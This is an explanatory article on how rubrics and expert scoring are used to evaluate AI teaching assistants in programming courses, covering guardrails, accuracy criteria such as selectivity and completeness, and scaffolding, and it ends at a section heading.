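# Rubric-based evaluation of AI teaching assistants in programming courses

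## AI teaching assistants, rubrics and one classroom evaluation

An AI teaching assistant answers students' questions in a course using a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns from a very large body of text to generate replies. In programming courses, students use these assistants when they don't understand an error message, when a program runs but gives the wrong result, or when they have forgotten how a loop works. The assistant is available at any hour, and several hundred students can use it at once. But its answers may be wrong, too long, or too advanced for beginners, and teachers need a way to find out how often this happens. One way is rubric-based evaluation, in which people who know the subject score a sample of the assistant's answers against written criteria, with a description of what earns each score.

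### How an assistant works, and what a guardrail does

CodeHelp is a convenient example because its developers published the design in detail and other researchers later used it in their own courses. *CodeHelp* (Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues, 2023) describes a web form with four fields: the programming language, the relevant code, any error message, and the student's question. The student submits the form and gets a written explanation under a prominent warning that it may be incorrect. The developers tried the system for 12 weeks with 52 students in a first-year computer and data science course.

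Much of CodeHelp's design addresses the risk that the model will help too much. The developers cite a study by Arto Hellas and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, replied to beginners' requests for help, and 99% of the replies contained source code. A student who receives a finished program can hand it in without understanding it. CodeHelp therefore has a guardrail, which in this field means an instruction or filter that stops the assistant from doing something, usually giving students a finished solution.

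CodeHelp adds a sentence to every question asking for no example code, but the models of 2023 often produced code anyway. It therefore generates two replies to each question, checks both for code blocks and for any terms the instructor wants to keep out, and keeps the better one. If that reply still contains code, CodeHelp asks a second model to rewrite it without code, because simply deleting the code would leave sentences that refer to it. A separate prompt runs alongside the main one and checks whether the student has supplied enough information for a useful reply. If not, the student sees a request for the missing details followed by an attempt at an answer, so that nobody gets stuck in a loop of clarifications.

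Guardrails on AI teaching assistants vary in strictness. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) built four versions of one assistant for an experiment with 132 students in a beginners' Python course. They instructed all four to withhold the solution. Two versions gave short, direct explanations but no complete code, and the other two had instructions to reply only with Socratic guiding questions. Within each pair, one version received the problem statement and the student's current code, while the other received only the conversation so far. Students sent about 11 messages per problem to the question-only assistant that had no access to their code, and four or five to each of the others.

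### Scoring the assistant's answers instead of the student's code

Language models also grade students' programs, which is a different task from the evaluation of a teaching assistant, where someone else judges the model's own work. Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, had 18 models grade 6,081 student answers from four years of tests in an introductory programming course. The prompt required each model to work out its own solution, compare it with the student's, and grade the answer as correct (1 point), almost correct (0.5 points) or incorrect (0 points).

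The standard of good work also differs between students and AI teaching assistants. If a student writes a function that tests whether a number is prime, its quality depends almost entirely on whether it works, which a teacher can check by running it on a few numbers. The same working function would be a poor reply from an assistant to a beginner whose exercise is to write it. A good reply might contain no code and only explain why it is enough to try divisors up to the square root. A person has to read that explanation and judge whether it is clear to someone in their third week of programming, because no test suite can show this.

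Rubrics give that view some structure. Teachers have long used them to grade essays, talks and science projects. ASCD's *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics*, an article from a professional association for educators, names three essential features: evaluative criteria, quality definitions and a scoring strategy. A criterion is one quality that gets its own score, such as accuracy. The quality definitions describe work at each level, from poor to excellent, which gives each score a more definite meaning than its rank alone. The scoring strategy determines whether the rater, the person who reads and scores the work, scores each criterion separately or makes a single judgement of the whole. The three grades that Jukiewicz used come with short descriptions, so they amount to a small rubric of the single-judgement kind. Separate scores are more informative for an assistant's answers, because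 an explanation can be entirely correct but hard to follow.

Unlike the agree-or-disagree scales in student surveys, a rubric describes what each level means. Two students who both tick 4 out of 5 for "this answer was helpful" may have different things in mind, and nobody can tell what from the number alone. Two raters with a rubric can refer to its wording when they argue about whether an answer was a little wordy or so long that it buried the point. They will still sometimes disagree, since words like "minor" and "mostly" can be interpreted differently.

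### Where the criteria came from: what students asked for

Students are one source of rubric criteria. For *Desirable Characteristics for AI Teaching Assistants in Programming Education*, Denny, MacNeil and colleagues (2024) gave a large introductory course at the University of Auckland access to CodeHelp in October 2023. The tool ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Over 13 days, 813 students sent 6,051 queries, at a total cost of US$510.

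The students worked through three prepared tasks in a weekly lab. In one, they gave CodeHelp an unfinished function for testing prime numbers and asked it to write the rest, which the guardrail was meant to prevent. In the other two, they pasted in a faulty function and asked for help with the bug. One function was meant to detect repeated values in an array, and the other to add up the values surrounding a cell in a grid. After each task they rated the response for correctness and helpfulness, and a large majority agreed that the responses were both. They then answered an open question about which characteristics matter most in making an automated programming assistant suitable for a programming course. Three of the researchers independently coded a sample of the replies, met to compare their codes, and arrived at three themes.

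One theme was scaffolding, a term from educational research for help that lets a learner do a task they could not yet do alone, and that the helper withdraws as the learner improves. "One key idea is that it shouldn't supply code," one student wrote. Others wanted the assistant to break a problem into steps, point them to the small part of the program that needed changing, or ask questions that contained a clue. Several liked the idea of seeing more than one way to solve a problem.

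The researchers grouped comments on whether an explanation suits its reader under "appropriateness". Students asked for simple language, hints in a bulleted list, and information about their own problem rather than general remarks on the topic. They also wanted the assistant to use only methods the course had already taught. One complained that ChatGPT "may suggest far more complex solutions that a beginner cannot yet understand". But another student wanted enough detail to understand how to fix the issue, and a third wanted explanations that varied with the asker's experience.

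The remaining theme, user experience, covers students' wish to find their own way to a solution, which Denny and colleagues call agency, their wish for quick help at any hour, and their demand for accuracy. "Having an automated programming assistant that is very accurate is essential," a student wrote. The researchers introduce this demand with the words "most importantly", but that ranking is their own judgement. They report themes and illustrative quotations without counting how many students raised each point, so the study cannot show that more students cared about accuracy than about, say, plain language.

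The students' wish list may not fully reflect what they want, because they wrote it as part of their coursework, straight after using a tool that withholds code. Denny and colleagues note that in earlier one-to-one interviews about human tutors, students said they sometimes just want the answer when a deadline is close, and that students may admit this more readily in an interview than on a questionnaire. A year later, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) studied students' behaviour in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*. They set the same kind of lab, with the same three problems, but added a "See Solution" button that switched the guardrail off. Half of the 885 students pressed it at least once, and 14% pressed it for all three problems. Some only wanted to check work they had already done, so pressing the button does not prove copying. The guardrailed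 assistant in that study also had no access to the problem description, which may have made its help worse and the button more tempting.

A survey by Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026), *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, points the same way. It asked 90 students and 50 educators whether an assistant should give direct help or indirect hints. Direct help was the choice of 68% of the students, while 62% of the educators chose hints. The Auckland themes are therefore decent evidence of what students value when asked to reflect on learning, but weaker evidence of what the same students will want when they cannot find a bug.

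An assistant that supplies no code can still give away the solution. One query that Denny and colleagues reproduce consisted of the faulty function for detecting repeated values and the words "it contains a bug". CodeHelp's response had no block of code, as its developers intended, but it gave the whole repair in words by saying to start the inner loop from i + 1 instead of i. A filter that looks for code would pass this answer. Whether the answer left the student anything to work out is a matter of judgement, which is a reason to have people score answers in addition to any automatic check.

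### A worked evaluation: a tutor for finance and software design

In *From Domain Understanding to Design Readiness*, Wlodarski (2026) drew on the Auckland themes to build a rubric and applied it to real classroom transcripts. The study is small, and Wlodarski reports the procedure fully enough for others to follow, which makes it a useful example of how such an evaluation works.

The evaluation took place in a master's course on functional programming in California in autumn 2024, with 29 students. Teams of three or four had to design an automated trading system for cryptocurrency arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences between markets. Most students knew little about finance or about Domain-Driven Design, a method of modelling software in the terms of the business it serves, which the project required. The previous year, the instructor had gone from team to team in class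 and then spent another 10 to 30 minutes afterwards with groups that still had questions. An AI tutor was meant to fill those gaps in knowledge before the students came to class.

The tutor was a customised version of ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The instructor wrote a detailed prompt specifying the tutor's role, constraints and answer format, and uploaded lecture slides, the project specification and an exemplary student solution as reference material. Before the semester, the instructor tested the configuration on scripted questions and revised it until the answers were consistently acceptable across five trials. Students received the fourth version, which nobody changed afterwards.

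Students completed three sessions as individual homework, each taking roughly 20 to 45 minutes. The first covered finance, the second covered the basic concepts of Domain-Driven Design, and the third applied those concepts to the project. In each session, students ran two prescribed prompts word for word and submitted the transcript. They could ask follow-up questions, but Wlodarski excluded these from the analysis to keep the answers comparable. The 29 students produced 174 prompt-answer pairs across the three sessions. Wlodarski randomly selected ten students' transcripts from each session and kept both pairs from each, which gave 60 pairs, or 34.5% of the total. The course instructor scored all 60.

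The rubric has five criteria, each with four levels from 3 down to 0. In condensed form:

| Criterion | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No errors of fact or concept | Small slips that would not lead a student far astray | Errors or dated material that could cause misunderstanding | Serious errors; the answer misleads |
| Relevance | Deals directly with the question, in its context | Mostly on the question, with a slight digression or wrong assumption | Misreads the question or strays a good deal | Does not deal with the question |
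| Pedagogical value | Ordered reasoning, right terms, fitting examples, enough depth | Useful, but thin in places or missing a key detail | Superficial; lacks reasoning or examples a learner needs | Explains next to nothing |
| Cognitive load | Concise, well ordered, at the student's level | Clear on the whole, somewhat wordy or repetitive | Hard to follow because of length, ambiguity or poor order | Disorganised, too technical or overloaded |
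| Supportiveness | Recognises the student's effort and warmly encourages further exploration | Some encouragement, but formulaic | Hardly any warmth, though nothing discouraging | Dismissive or negative |

In psychology, cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation make on working memory. The label is a little confusing in this rubric because a high score means that the answer puts a *low* load on the reader.

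Wlodarski included accuracy because language models sometimes invent facts, and relevance because they sometimes wander off topic. He uses pedagogical value as a proxy for the scaffolding that the Auckland students asked for, and cognitive load as a proxy for appropriateness. None of the three Auckland themes is about praise, and Wlodarski added supportiveness himself. He acknowledges that it is an improvised measure (brief praise plus an invitation to explore further), not a validated scale.

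Wlodarski describes scaffolding as not providing solutions, but the level descriptions for pedagogical value, the criterion derived from it, omit this and cover structure, terminology, examples and depth. A clear answer with a good example would score 3 even if it gave away the whole solution. This does little harm in a session on what cryptocurrency arbitrage is, where the student has no exercise to solve. It would matter a great deal in a debugging lab, and anyone who used the rubric there would have to add a requirement not to provide solutions.

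In response to a prescribed prompt for the typical components of an automated arbitrage platform, one student's tutor returned a list of labels with hardly any explanation. Using the level descriptions, the instructor gave this answer 1 out of 3 for pedagogical value. It was the only one of the 60 answers to score that low on this criterion.

The tutor's average scores, as percentages of the maximum, were 98.9% for accuracy, 92.2% for relevance, 89.4% for pedagogical value, 82.78% for cognitive load and 37.78% for supportiveness. The supportiveness score puts the typical answer a little above level 1, which means neutral in tone. The tutor offered encouragement only where the prescribed prompt mentioned something the student had completed. CodeHelp, by contrast, is instructed to be positive and encouraging, and one of its responses in the Auckland study ends with "Keep going, you're doing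 great!" The low score may therefore reflect a missing instruction in the tutor's configuration more than a fixed trait of the model, and Wlodarski proposes adding one.

These percentages don't show what current models can do, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was already old at the time. Wlodarski describes it as the latest version then available, but OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o mini for most ChatGPT users before the autumn semester began (*GPT‑4o mini*, 18 July 2024). The subject matter also limits the figures, since the tutor explained finance and design concepts and did not have to find a bug in a beginner's code or decide how much of the fix to reveal. Other courses can still use the method of fixed prompts, a random sample and written levels.

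Because every student ran the same six fixed prompts, the 60 scored answers are ten answers to each of six questions, and the instructor had prepared the tutor for questions of that sort. The scores show how reliably the tutor handled those six questions, but very little about how it responds when a student types only "it contains a bug". Wlodarski also didn't test a second model or score human answers to the same prompts, so we can't tell whether 89.4% for pedagogical value is better or worse than a good teaching assistant would have managed in the same half hour.

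The instructor who had tuned the tutor also judged its answers. Wlodarski argues that nobody was better qualified to do so, which is probably true, but this arrangement also makes generous scoring hardest to rule out. As a check, he had two teaching assistants independently score a subset of the transcripts, and their ratings were close to the instructor's. He also recalculated the results with each session left out in turn, and the overall findings did not change.

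## Accuracy and relevance

Wlodarski's rubric gives accuracy a single score from 0 to 3. That works for a question such as what cryptocurrency arbitrage is, but less well when a student asks why a program fails, because the reply usually makes several claims: that the program has a bug, that the bug is on a particular line, that it explains what the student sees, and that a certain change will fix it. Any one of these can be false while the rest are true. A teacher who reads the average score can't tell whether the assistant overlooks bugs or makes them up. Researchers who study debugging help therefore tend to split accuracy into smaller questions.

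### One bug and four replies

The repeated-values exercise from the Auckland lab is a handy example, since its faulty function needs only one repair. A Python version looks like this:

```python
def has_repeats(values):
    for i in range(len(values)):
        for j in range(i, len(values)):
            if values[i] == values[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

The outer loop takes each position i in the list, and the inner loop should compare the value there with every later value. But the inner loop starts at i itself. Given the list 4, 7, 9, the function begins by comparing the 4 with itself, finds a match and returns True. It returns True for every list that isn't empty. If the inner loop starts at i + 1, the function works.

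Suppose a student pastes in the function and writes, "It says True for every list. Why?" Here are four replies that an assistant might give, all invented:

| Name | Reply |
|---|---|
| Clean answer | Your inner loop starts at i, so it compares each value with itself, and that always matches. Start it at i + 1. |
| Extra bug | The clean answer, followed by: Your outer loop also runs one step too far and will crash at the end of the list. Change it to range(len(values) - 1). |
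| Lecture | A nested loop is a loop inside another loop. The inner loop starts afresh on every pass of the outer one, so nested loops can be slow on long lists. |
| Wrong cause | Your function returns True too early. Store the result in a variable and return it after both loops have finished. |

The "extra bug" reply warns of a crash that can't happen, because Python's range stops the outer loop in the student's function at the last valid position. The edit it recommends is harmless, though, and a student who makes both changes ends up with a working program. A student who follows the "wrong cause" reply is left with a broken program, because the 4 still equals itself and the stored result is still True.

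### Six questions about accuracy

The easiest test is whether the assistant noticed a real mistake. In *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback* (2024), Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues call this perceptivity, and a reply passes if it mentions at least one actual issue in the student's code. A reply could pass by correctly warning that a value is matching itself, yet not say where, or blame the wrong line. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) coded location separately, with categories for naming the faulty part, pointing only to a general area, giving no location, and pointing to the wrong place.

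Completeness means that the reply covers all the real mistakes. If the program has only one bug, a reply that finds it is complete. But suppose the exercise had asked for the repeated value instead of True. The function would then contain two mistakes, and the clean answer would deal with only one of them. To score completeness, a rater needs a list of everything wrong with the program, which somebody has to make by comparing the program with the exercise.

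Selectivity, by contrast, means that the reply mentions no mistakes that aren't in the student's program. Of the questions about bugs, the "extra bug" reply fails only this one. Selectivity matters in teaching because a beginner often can't tell which reported mistakes are real, and may spend an hour on one that doesn't exist. But it means little without perceptivity. The lecture passes because it makes no claim about the student's program, and a blank reply would pass for the same reason.

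The explanation can also be wrong when the diagnosis is right. The advice "Start the inner loop at i + 1, because Python counts from 1" would repair the function but teach the student something false, since Python counts from 0. If the assistant instead explained the self-comparison correctly but suggested starting the inner loop at 1, the fix would fail, because the function would still compare the second value with itself and return True for any list of two or more values.

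Whether a fix works is the one question a computer can often settle, by running the repaired program. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) applied this kind of check to a related form of help, test cases that expose the fault in a student's program. Each test case consists of an input and the output a correct program should give. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated them for a Python course in autumn 2025. A test case is valid if the student's program fails it and the reference solution passes it, and 66% of the generated cases were valid. In another 24%, both programs failed, so the expected output was presumably wrong. The remaining 10% exposed no difference between the programs. For has_repeats, the list 4, 7, 9 with the expected answer False is a valid test, but the list 4, 4, 9 with the expected answer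 True is useless because the faulty function happens to answer it correctly.

Scored question by question, the four replies look like this:

| Question | Clean answer | Extra bug | Lecture | Wrong cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices a real mistake? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Locates it? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Finds all the mistakes? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Invents none? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
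| Explains correctly? | Yes | Partly | Yes, but about loops in general | No |
| Proposes a fix that works? | Yes | Yes | Offers none | No |
| Relevant to this student? | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes |

The "extra bug" reply is hard to score on a single scale. One rater could reasonably give it a 2 in Wlodarski's rubric, the level for small slips, because the recommended edit does no damage. Another could reasonably give it a 1, because the student may come away believing that range(len(values)) overruns the list, and that belief will cause trouble in later exercises. With separate questions, the raters could agree that the reply found the bug and made up another, and then discuss how much the invented bug matters.

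### Relevance

A relevant answer addresses the student's own question and code and leaves out anything that doesn't help with either. Everything in the lecture is true, but it doesn't tell the student why the function always returns True. The "wrong cause" reply addresses the student's problem but misdiagnoses it. A rubric that merged accuracy and relevance might give both replies the same middling score, even though the lecture's author needs to look at the code and the "wrong cause" author needs to understand it.

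Researchers define relevance differently. *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a survey in which ten programmers with one to three years' experience rated explanations of faulty code. An explanation counted as relevant if it dealt directly with the fault and as accurate if it was technically correct, while a separate criterion, conciseness, covered unnecessary information. Wlodarski counted padding under relevance, and some of his tutor's answers lost marks for introductions and closing summaries that added nothing. Either approach is workable, but if padding lowers the scores for relevance, conciseness and cognitive load, an answer is penalised three times for the same flaw.

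The same goes for invented bugs. Wlodarski's level 2 for relevance allows for "incorrect assumptions", so a strict rater could mark the "extra bug" reply down for both accuracy and relevance. It's simpler to count false statements only under accuracy, and to mark down relevance only for statements that would be beside the point even if true.

A reply can be true but irrelevant to the student's question. In *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* (2023), Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues found that 17 of 150 replies recommended features the course had not taught and did not plan to teach, such as error handling and particular library functions. This is sound advice for a working programmer, but it gives a beginner with a broken loop a second problem to think about. For has_repeats, an assistant might point out that a Python set would find repeats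 faster, which is true and would be useful in a lesson on efficiency but doesn't answer the question.

Relevance also depends on what the student asked, so a rater has to read the student's message alongside the reply. If the student had written "How do nested loops work?" without any code, the lecture would be a decent answer. If the student had written only "my function for repeats is broken", the assistant could do little more than ask to see the code or list common causes. Sometimes the message doesn't help much. Hellas and colleagues left students' messages out of their prompts because most showed only that the student was struggling. They gave the model the exercise, the code and one standard question instead.

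The information an assistant receives matters just as much. An assistant that receives only the conversation, like two of the four that Eastwood and colleagues built, can't determine where the inner loop starts unless the student mentions it. An assistant that receives the code but not the exercise can't determine whether the function should return True or the repeated value. In Wlodarski's course, the tutor's reference material contained little on finance beyond the project specification, and some of the tutor's finance answers introduced terms the project didn't need.

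In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) tested each piece of context by removing it from the prompt. They kept the student's question and code, the exercise description, the failing tests, the style checker's warnings, the programming language and the student's preferred natural language. Only the line number to which the student had attached the question made no difference. One of their examples suggests that this is because students often attach a question to the place where they are confused, which may not be where the bug is. A student whose distance calculation was slightly off suspected an error in the formula and put the question at the top of the program. The mistake was further down, where the program converted four angles to radians but never stored the results.

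An answer that is irrelevant because the assistant was not given the code is useless to the student, even if the model could not have done better without it. An evaluation of a course assistant should therefore score relevance against what the student needed, and separately record what information the assistant was given. The teacher can then tell whether to change the model or give the existing one access to the exercise text.

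### What experts found in 2023 and 2024

Later researchers borrowed the questions from a study by Hellas and colleagues, which drew its material from an open online Dart programming course at Aalto University in Finland. Students who failed the automatic tests could press a button to request help. The researchers took the 15 exercises with the most requests and sampled ten requests from each, 150 in all. The teacher responsible for the course reviewed the students' code and marked every issue that a teacher would comment on, finding 275, or nearly two per program.

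GPT-3.5 identified at least one real issue in 82% of the programs and all of them in 55%, but 48% of its replies reported an issue that did not exist. The abstract gives better figures of 90%, 57% and 40%, which come from an initial comparison on 30 of the requests. A single accuracy score would have hidden most of this. A teacher told only that the model finds a real issue in about four out of five programs might well deploy it, but might hesitate on learning that nearly half the replies also include a false one.

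One of the false alarms closely resembles the "extra bug" reply. A student was printing a list in reverse and started the loop at the length of the list, one position past the end. GPT-3.5 correctly identified this error, but its reply also included an instruction to delete an extra closing brace that did not exist. On that exercise, the model found all the issues in all ten programs, but four of its ten replies also included issues that did not exist.

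The model's accuracy depended heavily on the type of mistake. Its reply covered all of a program's issues 73% of the time when the fault was in a loop, but only 35% of the time when it was in a condition, such as a wrong or missing "if". The model also did poorly with output that had to match a prescribed format. On an exercise that only asked students to read two numbers and print their difference, it found every issue in one program out of ten and invented at least one issue in nine. Exercises that look trivial to a programmer can be hard for an assistant, so the choice of exercises can greatly change an accuracy figure.

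*Evaluating Language Models for Generating and Judging Programming Feedback* (Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues, 2024) compared eight models on 57 Python exercises for beginners. Each exercise came with a faulty program and a description of its one bug. Two expert programmers scored the 456 replies, judging the explanations and the proposed fixes separately. GPT-4o, the strongest model, correctly explained the bug in 98% of cases and gave the required fix in 93%, but only 44% of its explanations were selective.

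GPT-4o scored worse for made-up bugs than the older GPT-3.5 had in Finland, but the two evaluations defined them differently. Hellas and colleagues counted only issues that did not exist, while the newer criterion also failed replies that raised real but irrelevant issues without saying they were irrelevant. The stronger models often added suggestions about performance, such as replacing a loop with a built-in function, while weaker models more often added false claims. Much of GPT-4o's low score may therefore reflect irrelevant additions to otherwise correct replies. Separate criteria for false and unnecessary additions would have shown how much.

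### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies report much better selectivity, at least for short explanations. In *Narrowing the Gap* (2025), Lee Solano, Koutcheme and colleagues studied eight models' explanations of error messages for students learning C. Each model explained the same 100 real errors, half from compiling programs and half from running them. Four experienced members of a first-year teaching team scored the 800 explanations on eight yes-or-no criteria, without knowing which model had produced them. Three criteria concern accuracy: correctness, selectivity and completeness. The others cover clarity, suitability for novices, whether the explanation gives the solution away, whether it helps too much, and whether it includes a guiding question or statement.

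GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, passed on correctness in 92% of cases, on selectivity in 90% and on completeness in 87%. The replies students had originally received, from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini, passed in 86%, 71% and 68%. The older replies were nearly as likely to be technically correct, but they more often included something wrong or irrelevant or left out something important.

| Study | Material | Model | Correct about a mistake | Complete | Selective |
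|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellas and colleagues | 150 help requests, often with several issues | GPT-3.5 | 82% | 55% | 52% |
| Koutcheme and colleagues | 57 programs with one bug each | GPT-4o | 98% | not scored | 44% |
| Lee Solano and colleagues | 100 compiler and run-time errors | GPT-4.1 | 92% | 87% | 90% |

The columns share headings, but the criteria behind them differ. Hellas and colleagues considered a reply complete if it covered every issue in the program, while Lee Solano and colleagues looked for all the information critical to understanding one error message. The prompts also differed. GPT-4.1 had instructions to write one short sentence about the message, one or two about likely causes and one or two of guidance, which leaves little room for irrelevant advice about built-in functions. Better models surely account for part of the rise in selectivity, but these figures don't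 show how large a part.

A tutor that is accurate on prepared material can also be much less accurate in a classroom. Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler tested a spoken tutor for Scratch, a language in which children build programs from coloured blocks. The tutor was built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and could see the learner's screen. In a pilot, a researcher with a studio microphone in a quiet room worked through 24 programs with planted errors and opened each conversation by describing the fault neutrally. Then 23 children aged 9 to 13 used the tutor in their lessons. The tutor missed the error in 15.7% of the 51 pilot turns that came while an error was present or under discussion, and in 61.5% of the 603 such turns in the classroom.

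The share of turns with a central factual error changed little between the pilot and the classroom, from 15.3% to 17.0%. Turns that were imprecise or misleading by omission rose from 4.8% to 19.1%, but the largest change was in what the tutor failed to notice. It could describe one block accurately while missing the mistake in another, so a rater who checked only whether its statements were true would have missed much of the decline. The tutor also misread the children's questions more often. When a child asked how to make a starfish go straight, it took the question to be about speed. The researchers judged that 80.3% of classroom turns properly fit what the child had just said or done, compared with all 124 turns in the pilot.

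These percentages need careful interpretation. The researchers coded each turn separately, so a missed error counts again on every turn while it remains in the program. A tutor may also have good reason to leave one error for later while it deals with another. Several things changed between the pilot and the classroom, including the noise, the model version and, probably most important, the person describing the problem. About 91% of the children's spoken prompts were responses to the tutor, and few explained a fault the way the researcher had. Missed errors and false reports also need to be considered together, because in the only classroom session where the tutor missed no errors, it reported 11 that didn't exist.

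Van Mullem and colleagues tested newer models, though a language model did the scoring. They drew 200 of the 1,140 questions that students had asked in one semester of an introductory Python course and removed 30, mostly for privacy or lack of context. An expert wrote a reference answer to each of the remaining 170. The LLM judge, calibrated on 100 answers that an expert had scored, scored each model's reply from 0 to 5 by how many of the reference answer's teaching points it covered.

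The teaching staff's original replies to students averaged 2.925, compared with 3.335 for Gemini 3 Flash. Of the recent Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models in the comparison, only GPT-5 mini scored below the staff. The staff and model averages don't cover quite the same questions, because staff had answered only 134 of the 170. The measure also favors replies that cover more of the reference answer, so a busy teacher's single well-aimed hint may score lower and still help the student make progress. Even so, the benchmark compares the assistant with the help that students actually get.

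Human help is an imperfect standard for judging AI teaching assistants. In *Closing the Loop* (2025), Phung, Brooks and colleagues let 82 students in an online data science course request hints from GPT-4o and pass the problem to an instructor if a hint didn't help. Students rated 146 of the 673 hints (22%) as unhelpful and escalated 16 of those. One of the researchers, an experienced Python teacher, judged roughly half of the instructor's replies to be incorrect or insufficient. These cases were few and unusually difficult, so they don't show how accurate instructors are on ordinary questions, but they do suggest that neither instructors nor AI assistants can be expected to answer all of the hardest questions correctly.

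None of these studies had people score the leading models of late 2026. The most recent human scores are for GPT-4.1 and a voice model that Google released in 2025. Newer systems would probably do better on the same material.

### When nearly every answer gets full marks

A ceiling effect occurs when scores pile up at the top of a scale, so that the scale can no longer distinguish good from better. Wlodarski acknowledges one in his accuracy scores. Of the 60 answers, 58 received full marks. The other two had small flaws: one repeated a slightly misleading description of a design concept that is common on the web, and the other used an example with an event name that didn't quite fit. Relevance came close to the ceiling as well, with no answer below 2 out of 3. (His average of 92.2% implies full marks for 46 answers, or 77%. He reports 82.5%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of answers.)

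If a different model got full marks on all 60 answers to the same six prompts, it would have beaten the old one by two minor slips, which is no basis for choosing between them. A standard 95% confidence interval for the old model's rate of full marks would run from about 89% to 99% even if the 60 answers were independent, and ten answers to the same question are hardly independent. An evaluator would need to score nearly 600 independent answers from each model to distinguish reliably between one that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 98% of the time.

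This is a problem only for comparisons. For a teacher who wants to know whether the tutor will mislead students about six prepared topics, 58 out of 60 is reassuring enough.

One remedy is harder test material. Programs with several mistakes are harder than programs with one, and the Finnish results suggest including faulty conditions and strict output formats. Tests for more advanced courses could include concurrent programs, in which several parts run at once and must wait for one another at the right moments. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which two models detected only about half of the errors in this coordination. Test material should also include correct programs. An evaluator could submit has_repeats with the loop already corrected, along with the message "it contains a bug", and see whether the assistant claims to find one.

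Realistic use also adds difficulty. Jacobs and colleagues used the same Scratch tasks in both phases of their study, and the children never got past the early ones, yet the tutor missed far more errors than it had in the pilot. Vague questions, half-finished programs and missing context, which are all to be expected in a course, can lower an assistant's near-perfect scores even when the programming is no harder.

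The other remedy is to ask more detailed questions about the same answers. In the 2024 comparison by Koutcheme and colleagues, GPT-4o explained the bug correctly in 56 of 57 programs and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, in 55, a difference too small to help a teacher choose between them. On selectivity, GPT-4o led by 25 to 20. Lee Solano and colleagues' experts gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen-32B, a model that anyone can download, the same 92% for correctness, but GPT-4.1 was ahead by 8 percentage points on selectivity and 9 on completeness. Those gaps are modest for 100 examples, and the experts agreed less closely on these two criteria than on correctness. More detailed questions tend to require more judgement, which makes the ratings less consistent.

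Assistants can also score about the same on a criterion when all of them have room to improve. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) reports automatic scores for four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, on tutoring dialogues in mathematics. The models scored between 91.5% and 100% for identifying the student's mistake. Their scores for locating it were lower but still close together, from 72.5% to 78%. They differed more on whether the reply gave the student a concrete next step, with scores from 46.5% to 63.5%. An evaluator who wants to compare assistants should therefore try the criteria on a small batch of answers from each before paying experts to score hundreds.

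## Scaffolding and the withholding of solutions

In the has_repeats example, the "clean answer", which told the student to start the inner loop at i + 1, passed every question about accuracy and relevance. Many teachers would still be unhappy with it, because finding the fix was the whole exercise. The student can type the change, pass the tests and learn very little about loops.

Scaffolding involves much more than withholding solutions, but evaluators often reduce it to one rule, that the assistant must not give the solution away. When researchers have compared assistants that tell students things directly with assistants that ask them questions, the ones that held back more have not reliably done better.

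### What scaffolding involves

The term "scaffolding" goes back to *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), which used it to describe how an adult helps a small child build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. The adult handles the parts of the task that are beyond the child, so the child can concentrate on the parts within reach. The University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists six things such a tutor does: interest the child in the task, simplify it, keep the child working towards the goal, point out where the child's attempt differs from the ideal, keep frustration down, and demonstrate what the ideal looks like.

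The child is supposed to end up building the pyramid alone, so the tutor has to withhold some help and leave something for the child to do. But withholding isn't on the list, and the list includes demonstration, which is close to the opposite. A tutor who only withheld help would be neglecting most of the job.

Demonstration alone doesn't work either. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a 1975 experiment in which young children learned to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give just enough information for the next move. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, which the experimenters called "disastrous".

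Later theorists treat adjusting help to the learner as central to scaffolding. In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) name three properties that separate scaffolding from help in general: contingency, which means fitting the help to what the learner has just shown; fading, which means reducing the help over time; and transfer of responsibility, which means the learner gradually takes over the task. The working rule for a tutor is to give more help after a failure and less after a success. Few guardrailed assistants do this. Hou and colleagues classify CodeHelp as a system that withholds the solution and provides some supporting structure, but neither increases its help when a student fails nor withdraws it when the student succeeds.

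A rater who reads a single answer can judge whether it withholds the solution and, given the student's message, can make a fair guess at whether the help suits the student. But fading is a change from one answer to the next, so a rater can't see it in a single answer. For example, one assistant might give a student the full solution to one loop bug, an explanation for the next and only a hint for a third, while another gives the same kinds of help in the reverse order. If raters score each answer separately and average the scores, the two assistants get the same result, though only the first is withdrawing its help. Raters need both the full sequence and some record of the student's progress, since withdrawing help from someone who is still lost isn't scaffolding. Wlodarski scored separate prompt-answer pairs and left out the students' follow-up questions, so his procedure could not have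 detected fading.

### The assistance dilemma

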